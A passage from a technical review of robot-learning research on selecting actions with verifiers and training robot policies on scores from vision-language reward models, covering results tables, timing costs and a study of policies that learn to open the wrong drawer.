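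Kwok and colleagues also found that the action error of V-GPS started to rise once it had more than eight candidates. They attribute this to the selection exploiting errors in the value function, as the theory of best-of-N selection predicts for some kinds of error. But action error is the distance from the expert's action, the same measure RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on, so V-GPS may sometimes have chosen a good action that the expert didn't take.

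Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, return to outcomes with a much simpler verifier. They let the policy attempt each task, record whether it succeeded, and give every action in the attempt that label. A small network then learns to tell actions from successful attempts and actions from failed ones apart. With equal numbers of both, its ideal score is

log( ρ⁺(s, a) / ρ⁻(s, a) ),

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the frequencies of action a in situation s among successful and failed attempts. The expert's action plays no part in this, so passing the cup on the right can score as well as passing it on the left.

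The weakness is that a failed attempt contains many harmless actions, and all of them count as failures. Park and colleagues therefore give more weight to moments when the choice seems to matter. At each moment they sample 32 candidates and measure how much these differ in the policy's internal representation. The weight is

w = e^(0.5 ũ),

where ũ is the number of standard deviations by which the disagreement exceeds the average for that attempt. A moment with average disagreement gets a weight of 1, and one that is a standard deviation above average gets 1.65. They cap the weight at 2.5.

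Disagreement among the candidates is an imperfect guide, because they also differ widely when there are two safe ways round a cup. Park and colleagues tested it by saving 500 moments in a simulator, trying different candidates from each and letting the policy finish the task. They then measured how much better the best candidate did than a random one. This improvement had a rank correlation of 0.49 with disagreement, so the weights tend to be right but are often wrong in individual cases. The test can't be run exactly on a real robot, because nobody can restore a physical scene precisely.

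On 18 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 43.1% of attempts on its own and in 44.1% when it picked at random among 16 candidates. A verifier with equal weights raised this to 50.6%, and DIVER's weights raised it to 54.7%. Robometer reached 50.1% in the same comparison by scoring videos of every candidate played out in the simulator, an advantage it could not have on a real robot.

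Unlike distance labels, outcome labels also require new physical trials. Park and colleagues' training data for the real robot consisted of 160 physical trials, 66 of them failures, whereas RoboMonkey's 20 million comparisons required no new trials.

### Selecting without a verifier

In *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that a separate verifier is unnecessary. They object that verifiers need extra training, are tied to particular datasets and fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their method, MG-Select, instead uses the policy's own confidence to choose among candidate actions.

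The policy builds an action from a sequence of tokens and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each step. MG-Select computes these probabilities twice, once with the full input (P) and once with the instruction, the robot's own position or both hidden (Q). A candidate's score is

C = Σ KL(Q_i ‖ P_i),

summed over the first few tokens. A high score means that the hidden information strongly affects the policy's prediction, which Jang and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. They pick the candidate with the highest score.

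Part of MG-Select's reported improvement comes from training the policy with parts of its input hidden, and the method works best with a policy trained this way. On RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks, this training alone raised success from 17.0% to 28.5%, and selection added another 2.5 points. Selection added more across all 24 tasks, raising the retrained policy's success by 5.4 points from 42.7% to 48.1%. Simply choosing the candidate with the highest probability under the policy reached 46.8%.

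Other teams report mixed results for MG-Select. Park and colleagues adapted it to two policies that don't output token probabilities. It raised π0.5's success rate on RoboCasa from 43.1% to 51.3%, a larger gain than any other method except DIVER achieved, but lowered the older π0's from 32.2% to 28.6%. Zhao and colleagues credit MG-Select with a gain of 5 points on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. However, their figures for MG-Select with π0-FAST are identical to those Jang and colleagues published, while their figure for the policy alone is lower (88.1% instead of 92.0%). Measured against Jang and colleagues' baseline, the gain is only 1.1 points.

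A policy's confidence in an action takes little computation and can evidently be useful, but it does not measure whether the action will work. A policy can give a high score to opening the wrong drawer. A verifier trained on outcomes could learn that such attempts fail.

### Results on real robots

The table lists the real-robot tests of all six methods. The intervals are rough 95% ranges that treat every attempt as independent.

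| Method | Policy | Attempts with each version | Success without selection | Success with selection | Gain in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | OpenVLA | 40 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 25 (4 to 46) |
| RoVer | Diffusion Policy | 70 | 72.9% | 88.6% | 16 (3 to 29) |
| VeriSpace | π0-FAST | 300 | 57.3% | 72.3% | 15 (7 to 23) |
| E-TTS | MolmoAct | 160 | 22.1% | 48.8% | 27 (17 to 37) |
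| DIVER | π0.5 | 96 | 58.3% | 71.9% | 14 (0 to 27) |
| MG-Select, familiar tasks | π0-FAST-DROID | 96 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 10 (−3 to 24) |
| MG-Select, unfamiliar objects | π0-FAST-DROID | 32 | 53.1% | 71.9% | 19 (−5 to 42) |

(The VeriSpace paper gives 58.3% for the policy alone, but its results for the six tasks average 57.3%.)

The gains can't be used to rank the methods because the policies and tasks differ. They suggest that selection often helps, though each team tested its own method and chose the tasks. VeriSpace and E-TTS have the most reliable results because their tests included the most attempts. MG-Select's result on familiar tasks also includes the effect of retraining the policy.

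The tests are too small to settle finer questions, such as whether DIVER's weighting is better than equal weights. It raised success on the real robot from 65.6% to 71.9%, which is only six more successes in 96 attempts. RoVer's results are more informative about where selection helps. Eight of its eleven additional successes came when objects were in positions missing from the training data, where the policy alone had succeeded only about half the time.

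### The time each decision takes

The robot has to wait while candidates are generated and scored. Kwok and colleagues report that OpenVLA alone needs about 0.15 seconds per action on an H100, a data-centre GPU. RoboMonkey needs about 0.65 seconds to sample and verify 16 candidates, or about 1.5 decisions a second. Each decision produces only one small movement, so the delay slows the arm considerably. This matters less when the object stays still, as a drawer does, but Kwok and colleagues accept that the method may be less suitable for tasks that need fast control.

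Scoring the candidates in parallel on more GPUs shortens each decision. VeriSpace takes 0.62 seconds per decision on one GPU and 0.28 seconds on eight, compared with 0.21 seconds for OpenVLA alone. Dai and colleagues process the image and instruction once and reuse the result for every candidate, which cuts RoVer's time for ten candidates from 0.41 to 0.09 seconds.

DIVER's network reuses what the policy has already computed and scores a candidate in under a millisecond. Robometer took 0.74 seconds in the same comparison. With a verifier this small, generating candidates takes almost all the time: about 0.2 seconds for 16 from π0.5 and 0.36 seconds from π0. Both policies output a chunk of movements, which spreads the delay over several steps.

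E-TTS, at the other extreme, is slow. Ye and colleagues measured an average of 8.35 seconds for E-CoT alone and 11 to 20 seconds with E-TTS, depending on the number of samples. They intend E-TTS for tasks such as rearranging objects, where success matters more than speed.

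## Training robots on learned scores in place of human rewards

When a policy trains on a reward model's scores, the model's errors can shape the robot's behavior. The most direct way to measure this effect is to train the same robot several times on the same task and with the same algorithm, changing only the source of the reward. This is expensive on real hardware because each reward needs its own training run.

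Three of the studies below use DSRL, an algorithm for policies that turn random noise step by step into a movement. DSRL leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the noise. If some noise makes the arm reach a drawer handle and other noise makes it miss, the network learns to choose the noise that makes the arm reach the handle. DSRL needs few attempts because it only selects from movements the policy can already produce.

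### One robot, three sources of reward

Lee and colleagues used DSRL to train a WidowX arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to pull a drawer open. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so it included at least 86 attempts. In one run, a person gave a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the others, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded each finished attempt from 1 to 5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

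| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with RoboReward produced about 64% of the human reward's improvement on the first task and 88% on the second. Over both tasks together, it fell short of the human reward by 17.5 points, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 36, so the difference could be chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is better supported, at 37.5 points (17 to 58). These intervals only cover chance variation in the final trials. Repeating the training could produce a better or worse policy, and Lee and colleagues report only one result per task and reward.

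Gemini's low result on the first task fits an error in its grades. It gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the gripper holding the monkey above the towel. If a policy gets full reward for this, training does little to teach it to let go of the toy.

The comparison also changes the form of the reward, because the person gave a yes-or-no verdict and the models gave a grade. Lee and colleagues tested both forms in Robomimic, a simulated benchmark, using fine-tuned copies of an older Qwen model. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's correct verdicts, but policies trained on learned yes-or-no verdicts did much worse, possibly because a wrong grade is often off by only one point, while a wrong verdict counts a failure as a full success.

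Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue the opposite, that VLMs are better at answering yes-or-no questions than at producing exact numbers, especially when a policy learns from scratch and most attempts are nowhere near success. Their method generates a video of the task being done correctly from the robot's starting position. If no frame of the real attempt comes close to the end of that video, the method sets the success reward to zero without querying the VLM. Otherwise, the VLM compares the closest frame with the starting image and the generated final image, and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure.

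These reference images raised the VLM's accuracy from 42% to 100% on one task, closing a tap. The method beat five reward-model baselines, including RoboReward and Robometer, on 12 simulated tasks and three tasks with a real Franka arm. But it also rewards the policy at every step for resembling the generated video. The results therefore support giving a VLM something to compare with, but don't show that a yes-or-no reward is better than a graded one.

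*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) also compares learned rewards with a correct reward, which is based on a manually defined success criterion. It reports three training runs for each reward on a real robot that puts a lid on a pot. A VLM with a prompt tuned on demonstrations produced policies about as good as those trained on the correct reward. Without tuning, the VLM gave frequent false positives and produced much weaker policies. After about 100 attempts, the tuned version had a 20% higher success rate. A learned judge can therefore match a correct reward on at least one real task, but a small change to the prompt can remove most of the benefit.

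### Letting the reward model end the attempt

Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a larger role. In their DSRL experiments, it scored progress throughout each attempt and also decided when the robot had succeeded. The reward at each step was

r_t = b_t + p_t,

where p_t is the predicted progress, from 0 to 1, and b_t is −1 until Robometer detects success and 0 when it does. The penalty makes it worthwhile to finish quickly. An attempt ended when the estimated probability of success passed 0.6, or after 240 steps.

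A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The policy π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts before training. After 10,000 steps of training, or about 40 minutes, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward 4B's. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the 30-point difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 57 points.

Liang and colleagues automated the verdicts, but people still had to reset the scene after each attempt, at least 42 times in a run of this length. The robot therefore could not have trained unattended, and whoever reset the scene could have recorded whether the attempt succeeded. The researchers also had no run with a human reward, so their result can't show how much, if at all, the automatic verdicts reduced performance.

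During training, the reward model RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of these were failures, many of them attempts in which the robot had moved the wrong object. The other reward model, Robometer, marked 18 attempts as successes, and all 18 were. However, in *CriticHack*, Robometer could hardly distinguish wrong-object failures from successes when the two drawers looked alike, so its accuracy here does not show that it detects them reliably.

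RoboReward was also used in a way it was not designed for. It was trained to score finished attempts, but here it scored unfinished ones, and the first score of 5 ended the attempt. Repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If a model checks a failing attempt 30 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false positive each time, it will wrongly end about 26% of such attempts.

These errors had more serious consequences in a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. When the reward model judged the first stage complete, the policy received the instruction for the second. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. π0 often drops the corn next to the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a 5, which let the robot move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy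 dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

On the bowl task, however, the policy improved from 20% to 55% even though RoboReward's scores were mostly wrong. This illustrates Zhang and colleagues' warning that a better policy does not prove that its reward measures progress accurately.

### Choosing which recordings to learn from

A reward model can also improve a policy by selecting its training data. Liang and colleagues took 50 recordings of a two-armed robot performing five tasks in random order and cut them into 615 segments. For each instruction, they kept the 100 segments that Robometer ranked highest and fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on them. The resulting policies succeeded at stirring a pot and opening a red drawer 4.5 times as often on average as those trained on the best alternative selection.

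The alternatives often found segments of the right task, but more of these showed failed or clumsy attempts. In a smaller test with known labels, the collection held three successes, two partial successes and two failures at unzipping a pencil case, along with recordings of other tasks. The top five by Robometer's progress score were the successes and partial successes, while RoboReward's top five were the two failures and three recordings of other tasks.

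Wu and colleagues improved a policy by training it further on its own attempts. They recorded 60 real attempts at each of four tasks and scored about ten frames from each attempt. Each attempt's score was the average of its three highest frame scores. They repeated the best attempts in the training data, cut promising ones off shortly after their scores peaked, and discarded the rest. The table gives success rates over 60 trials before and after this extra training, with attempts scored by either an untrained Qwen3-VL or their own Large Reward Model (LRM).

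| Task | Before | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Filtering can make a policy worse. On the drawer task, the policy lost 28 points (interval 12 to 44) after training on the attempts that Qwen3-VL preferred, whereas training on the LRM's choice from the same 60 attempts led to a gain. The LRM's gains on the can and the drawer are small enough to be chance, but all four tasks improved with its choices.

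Wu and colleagues did not compare these policies with one trained on all 60 attempts, or on the successes picked out by a person, so it is unclear whether the LRM's selection is as good as a human one. At 20 seconds per video, a person could sort 60 attempts in 20 minutes.

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The robot assembles a model aeroplane and a toy car, which takes three to five minutes. In training, the researchers give each recorded action more weight if predicted progress rises after it and less if progress falls. With the same starting policy and data, this weighting produced higher success rates than treating all actions equally.

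Grana first has to be adapted to such long tasks using labelled recordings. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot fumbles or loses progress, which takes 1.5 minutes per minute of video. If each recording lasts four minutes, labelling 15 takes an hour and a half and labelling 100 takes ten hours.

Offline reinforcement learning also works from recordings, but it learns from failures instead of discarding them. A reward model scores every step, and the algorithm estimates which actions led to higher reward. Liang and colleagues tried this on an SO-101 arm with a mixture of good and failed attempts at two tasks. Policies trained with Robometer's scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. The alternatives included a reward given only at the end of an attempt. Scoring every step can evidently be more useful than scoring only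 the outcome, because it also indicates which part of the attempt went well.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) reports a similar experiment on four real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 50 of the policy's own attempts for each. The paper's reward model led to the highest success rate on every task over 50 trials. But neither experiment had a person score the individual steps, so both compare learned scores only with simpler rewards and other learned scores.

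### Which failures to record

Tian and colleagues argued that reward models need recordings of real failures. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested how real those failures have to be. They recorded failures at five tasks in four ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on each collection.

| Source | How the failures come about | Recordings per task | Who labels them |
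|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guides the arm through a failure by hand, resets the objects and replays the movement on camera | 5 | People |
| Policy attempts | π0 attempts the task on the real robot | 20 | People |
| Human video | A person fails at the task with their own hands | 20 | People |
| Simulation | Software replays a success in a reconstruction of the scene and disturbs it, for example by letting go too early | 30 | The simulator |

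Each collection also includes some successes. The labels give partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Kinesthetic teaching takes the most time per recording, about twice as long as a policy attempt. Human video needs no robot, and simulation needs almost no further work once the scene is built.

They then used each version of Robometer to train π0 with DSRL on three of the tasks: removing the lid from a pot, pouring out a cup and stacking cups. Each run used the same warm-up data and 10,000 training steps. The evaluators ran 20 trials per task without knowing which policy they were testing.

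With the unadapted Robometer, the trained policies succeeded in 80% of trials with the lid, 35% with pouring and 5% with stacking, an average of 40%. Policies trained with the four adapted versions averaged between 60% and 73.3%. Kinesthetic teaching had the highest average, but it beat the lowest source by only eight successes in 60 trials, which could easily be chance. Failures that are easy to collect are therefore a reasonable choice, though the experiment is too small to show that all four sources are equally good.

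Cup stacking had a large effect on the averages. π0 succeeded in 45% of trials before training, and training on the unadapted Robometer's scores lowered that by 40 points, to 5%. In a recorded example, Robometer predicted about 0.5 progress before the robot had moved any cups, apparently because some were already stacked. If training had left this task at 45%, the unadapted model's average would have been 53%, 7 points below that of the weakest adapted version. On the lid task, success rates with the adapted versions ranged from 70% to 100%, so at least one did worse than the unadapted model's 80%.

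A person judged every attempt in the experiment, so it does not test whether a reward model can replace human labels in training. The reward combined the person's verdict with Robometer's progress score, in the same form as in Liang and colleagues' experiments. *RARM* (2026) also adds its learned score to the task's own success signal. These experiments test whether a learned score adds something useful to a correct verdict.

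This makes the collapse on cup stacking more worrying, because it happened even though the reward included the correct outcome of every attempt. A constant error of 0.5 should not have caused it. The penalty for each step without success would have been 0.5 instead of 1, and finishing early would still have earned a higher total reward. More likely, the score also varied with things unrelated to stacking, so at every step the policy could increase its reward in ways that didn't lead to success.

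More adaptation data did not always improve Robometer's ranking. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues measured this on 250 attempts by two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using human scores that gave partial credit. Ten policy attempts per task improved the ranking as much as five kinesthetic recordings did, but 20 made it worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures improved the ranking at up to ten per task and worsened it at 25 to 30. Human video had about the same effect at every dataset size.

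Larger collections also meant longer training, because each run took three steps per recording. The decline could therefore come from overtraining on a narrow set of tasks rather than from the extra data itself. With five recordings per task, plain untextured scenes worked as well as realistic ones, but with ten, realistic scenes improved Robometer while plain ones made it worse than before.

They also added failures from each source to the prompt of GVL, running on GPT-4o, but this made almost no difference. The videos that helped in Tian and colleagues' test came with written descriptions, whereas a recording with a single number for the whole attempt may give a frozen model too little information about what went wrong.

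### Does accuracy on recordings predict training results?

Scoring recorded attempts takes minutes, while training a robot takes hours and requires a person to reset it. Choosing a reward model by its benchmark result would save a lot of work if the model with the best result also produced the best policy. Two studies reach different conclusions on whether it does.

Lee and colleagues trained policies in Robomimic on reward models of varying accuracy and found that accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the policy's success (r = 0.83). They conclude that testing a reward model on recordings is an effective guide to how well training will go. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared test scores with policy success on a real robot for 15 pairs of reward model and task. Success had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's Kendall's tau (p = 0.139) and 0.24 with its AUROC (p = 0.391).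 They conclude that such tests can identify a broken reward model, such as the unadapted Robometer on cup stacking, but cannot reliably rank good ones.

The second result does not rule out a connection. With 15 pairs, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.76, which includes zero and only just excludes 0.83.

The range of model quality may explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues included a model with no reward training and checkpoints from different stages of training, so they compared poor reward models with good ones. Four of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' five were versions of Robometer that they had already picked for their good results on the same benchmark. If selection reduces the spread of model accuracy to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation r typically shrinks to

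r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For r = 0.83 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.41. Nobody has measured u, but the correlation can be strong across all reward models and still be weak among the best ones.

Noise in the success rates also lowers the correlation. A success rate from 20 trials is typically off by about 10 points. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, this noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.83 to 0.74. Differences between repeated training runs would reduce it further, to 0.55 if they also had a standard deviation of 20 points. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained once with each reward, so they could not measure this variation. Their 15 pairs also mix three tasks of different difficulty, and a policy can do well on an easy task with a mediocre reward.

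The studies also differ in how closely the reward models' tests resembled the policy training. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on the same simulated tasks they used to train the policies, and they used the grades they had checked for accuracy as the reward. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested theirs on attempts by π0.5 and MolmoAct2 but trained π0, which may fail in other ways. They also combined the scores with a human verdict, which may have made up for some of the reward models' errors.

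Tests of policies on recordings have a similar weakness. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compares 67 measures from such tests with success on a real robot. Five tracked success reliably, but only among 21 versions of one type of policy on one task, and none could compare different types of policy. The parallel is loose because these measures evaluate policies, not reward models, but the result is consistent with the idea that a test on recordings works best when little else varies.

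Other experiments mostly agree with Lee and colleagues about the order of reward models, though each compares only a few.

| Study | Where the policies trained | Reward models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Real robot, two tasks | 2 | The model with the lower benchmark error gave better policies on both tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulation, two tasks | 3 versions of Robometer | The version with the best ranking led to the fastest learning |
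| Cao and colleagues | Recorded data, two tasks | 4 | Lower error went with higher or equal success on both tasks |

In Wu and colleagues' simulated experiments, the starting policy had a success rate of 55.6%. After training, the rate was 57.4% with Robometer, 53.4% with RoboReward 8B and 51.1% with TOPReward. The three models came in the same order in Liang and colleagues' ranking test. However, two of the three left the policy worse than it started, so a laboratory cannot judge from the order alone whether training with a given model will help. Even training with the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, which left little room for differences between the models, and each figure comes from a single trained policy.

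A test on recordings is most useful for rejecting bad reward models before they take up robot time. The test is more informative if the recordings show the policy that will be trained, in the scene where it will train. The cup-stacking error, for instance, was visible in the first frames of a recorded attempt. Choosing between two models that both pass still requires training runs, preferably more than one with each model.

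## What policies learn when they are optimised against the score

A rising score during training does not show that a policy is getting better, because the score also rises when the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Checking for improvement therefore requires a separate measure of the outcome. This is easy in a simulator, where the positions of the objects show whether the task succeeded.

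*From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task in the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, using only success judgments from Qwen3-VL, based on video of each attempt. This vision-language model often classified an attempt as successful as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in any of five runs.

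The paper's remedy is to rewrite the VLM's instruction before training begins. It starts from a few successful demonstrations (three for each simulated task) with labels showing when the task is complete. Cutting each demonstration off at every frame produces many clips, most of which stop too early. The VLM judges the clips, and a second VLM looks at some of its mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one if it increases

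TNR + 0.01 · TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it passes. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false positives the priority. It also means that an instruction that leads the VLM to reject everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the search has to start several times to avoid getting stuck there.

On a can-moving task, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero but lowered true positives from 100% to 68.8%. This is a good trade for reinforcement learning. If the same rates applied to whole attempts and the policy succeeded 10% of the time, the VLM would reward 10 successes and about 23 failures in every 100 attempts with the old instruction, and about 7 successes and no failures with the new one. The search used the same clips that produced these rates, so the VLM may do worse on new attempts.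 The policies still improved, with success rates up to 40% higher in MetaWorld.

The unfinished clips can teach the VLM to wait until the task is complete, but they include no failures in which the robot works on the wrong object.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in policies trained on a learned reward. The upper drawer of their simulated cabinet starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further without opening the middle drawer far enough. The simulator records the outcome, while the reward model receives only eight frames of video and the instruction.

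Every training run started from the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. The runs differed only in the source of the reward. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, measured on 512 attempts per policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
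| True completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

After training on Robometer, the policy succeeded in about 27% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 25%. Wrong-object failures rose from a sixth of all failures to a third. They increased in all five runs, and by 9.2 points more than when the policy was trained on true completion (interval 5 to 13). The small increase with true completion could be due to chance.

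These figures exclude attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, which count as successes. The share of all attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with true completion.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with another drawer layout and a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. They compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Over five runs, among attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had mostly learned to pull a drawer open where it had previously achieved little, but not which drawer to pull.

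The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three trained policies for each reward, with no further training on the robot. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14-point difference between the two rewards has an interval of 4 to 25 points. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, and each policy trained on true completion did so 3 to 5 times. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, so recording only successes would have revealed little difference between the rewards.

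### Why the usual checks pass

Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures at near chance (AUROC 0.539), even though its overall AUROC was 0.850 and it made the policy succeed more often. A laboratory that checked only overall AUROC and policy success might reasonably trust the model and miss this weakness.

The success rate rose because Robometer scored both successes and wrong-object failures well above average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes could therefore become more common while attempts that achieved little became rarer, as in the earlier invented example.

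These averages also suggest that the problem would last for most of training. They imply that other failures scored about 0.18. If the scores stayed the same, wrong-object failures would keep scoring above average until only about one other failure remained for every 14 successes.

Luo and colleagues then rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. Robometer gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average score of 0.68 under the correct instruction and 0.75 under "open the top drawer". Attempts that had opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged only 0.60 under the same "top drawer" instruction. An instruction to pick up a cup lowered all the averages to below 0.02. Robometer therefore distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward 8B had the same weakness.

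Stronger optimisation can reverse the gain in success. In other experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 patterns of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In two of these runs, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and from 0.36 to 0.78. Successes fell from 12 and 10 in 64 attempts to 4 in each run, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 and 14 to 54 and 53. Training on true completion with the same 24 patterns gave 54 and 58 successes, so good choices were available. This is ordinary reward overoptimisation, and anyone tracking the success rate would notice it. The problem is much easier to miss in the main experiment, where success and wrong-object failures rose together.

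### Predicting the effect before training

Since the explanation depends only on how the reward model scores the starting policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that can be run before training:

1. Run the starting policy. They used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
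4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, training will probably make them more common.

Luo and colleagues tested the check on a task in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so it can stack the decoy instead of the target. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. Before training the policy on Robometer's scores, they made a prediction for each of three layouts.

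| Layout | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, decoy second and either near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

With the same reward model, swapping the two cubes changed whether the policy learned the right behaviour or the wrong one. In the two layouts where decoy stacks did not increase, the robot stacked the correct cube in 88% and 84% of attempts. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in all three layouts.

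In the last layout, the near-red cases alone pointed towards more decoy stacks, but the policy chooses one position for both colours. Luo and colleagues therefore combined the scores, which then favoured the target's position. Their prediction was correct, but someone who did not know how the policy chose a cube could have predicted the opposite.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of them were made before training. This is strong evidence that the check is useful on these two tasks, though no other group has yet repeated the work. The check also takes little labelling time. At 20 seconds per video, a person could label 120 attempts in 40 minutes and 512 in under three hours, compared with 28 hours for every attempt in one training run. The check also flagged Robometer on videos from the physical robot, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with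 0.10 for all attempts, although only ten of the 120 trials were wrong-object failures.

The main weakness is that people have to know which failures to look for. If they record only success or failure, they can't compare the scores of wrong-object failures with the rest. Rare failures may also be missing from the sample. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512.

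Training more gently does not fix a failed check. Luo and colleagues measured wrong-object failures at four points during training. The failures had already increased by the first point and kept increasing. Comparing scores between instructions did not work either. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction ranked successes below wrong-object failures in about 81% of pairs.

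### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the reward for moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, they restore the scene at each of the eight frames with the unnamed objects back where they started, then render new images and give them to the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer in its original position, with nothing accomplished.

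The repair lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking layout where training on Robometer's original scores had led the policy to choose the decoy, the repair eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repair opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

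Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Luo and colleagues also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

The repair hides side effects instead of penalising them. If a robot knocked over a cup while opening the correct drawer, the new images would show the cup upright and the attempt could still receive full reward, even on tasks where the damage matters more than opening the drawer.

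The repair also needs a simulator that can reconstruct the attempt, so it can't be applied directly to recordings of real attempts. The trained policy can still run on a physical robot, as the drawer experiment shows. On both tasks the simulator could measure success anyway, so the repair saved no work compared with using the true reward. It would be more valuable for a task whose success is hard to define in code, such as folding a shirt neatly, but Luo and colleagues did not test one. The policies they trained were also small and specialised, and succeeded in less than a quarter of attempts before training.

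### Training on harder failures

Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object in the scene. RoboReward had already trained on wrong-object examples, made by pairing successful videos with new instructions, but it still gave successes and wrong-object failures in the drawer task the same average score of 0.95. Too few of the new instructions may have differed from the originals only by naming a similar object nearby.

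Luo and colleagues got better results with a small classifier trained on examples from the task itself. They used 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator, including attempts by policies that had already been optimised against learned rewards. The classifier's average score was 0.05 for wrong-object failures and 0.12 for all attempts by the second starting policy. Training that policy on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Training it on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Training it on the product of the two scores gave about the same result as the classifier alone.

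A person could label 384 videos in a little over two hours, less time than it would take to label a whole training run. But the classifier works for only one task, and collecting the attempts on a physical robot would take much longer than labelling them.

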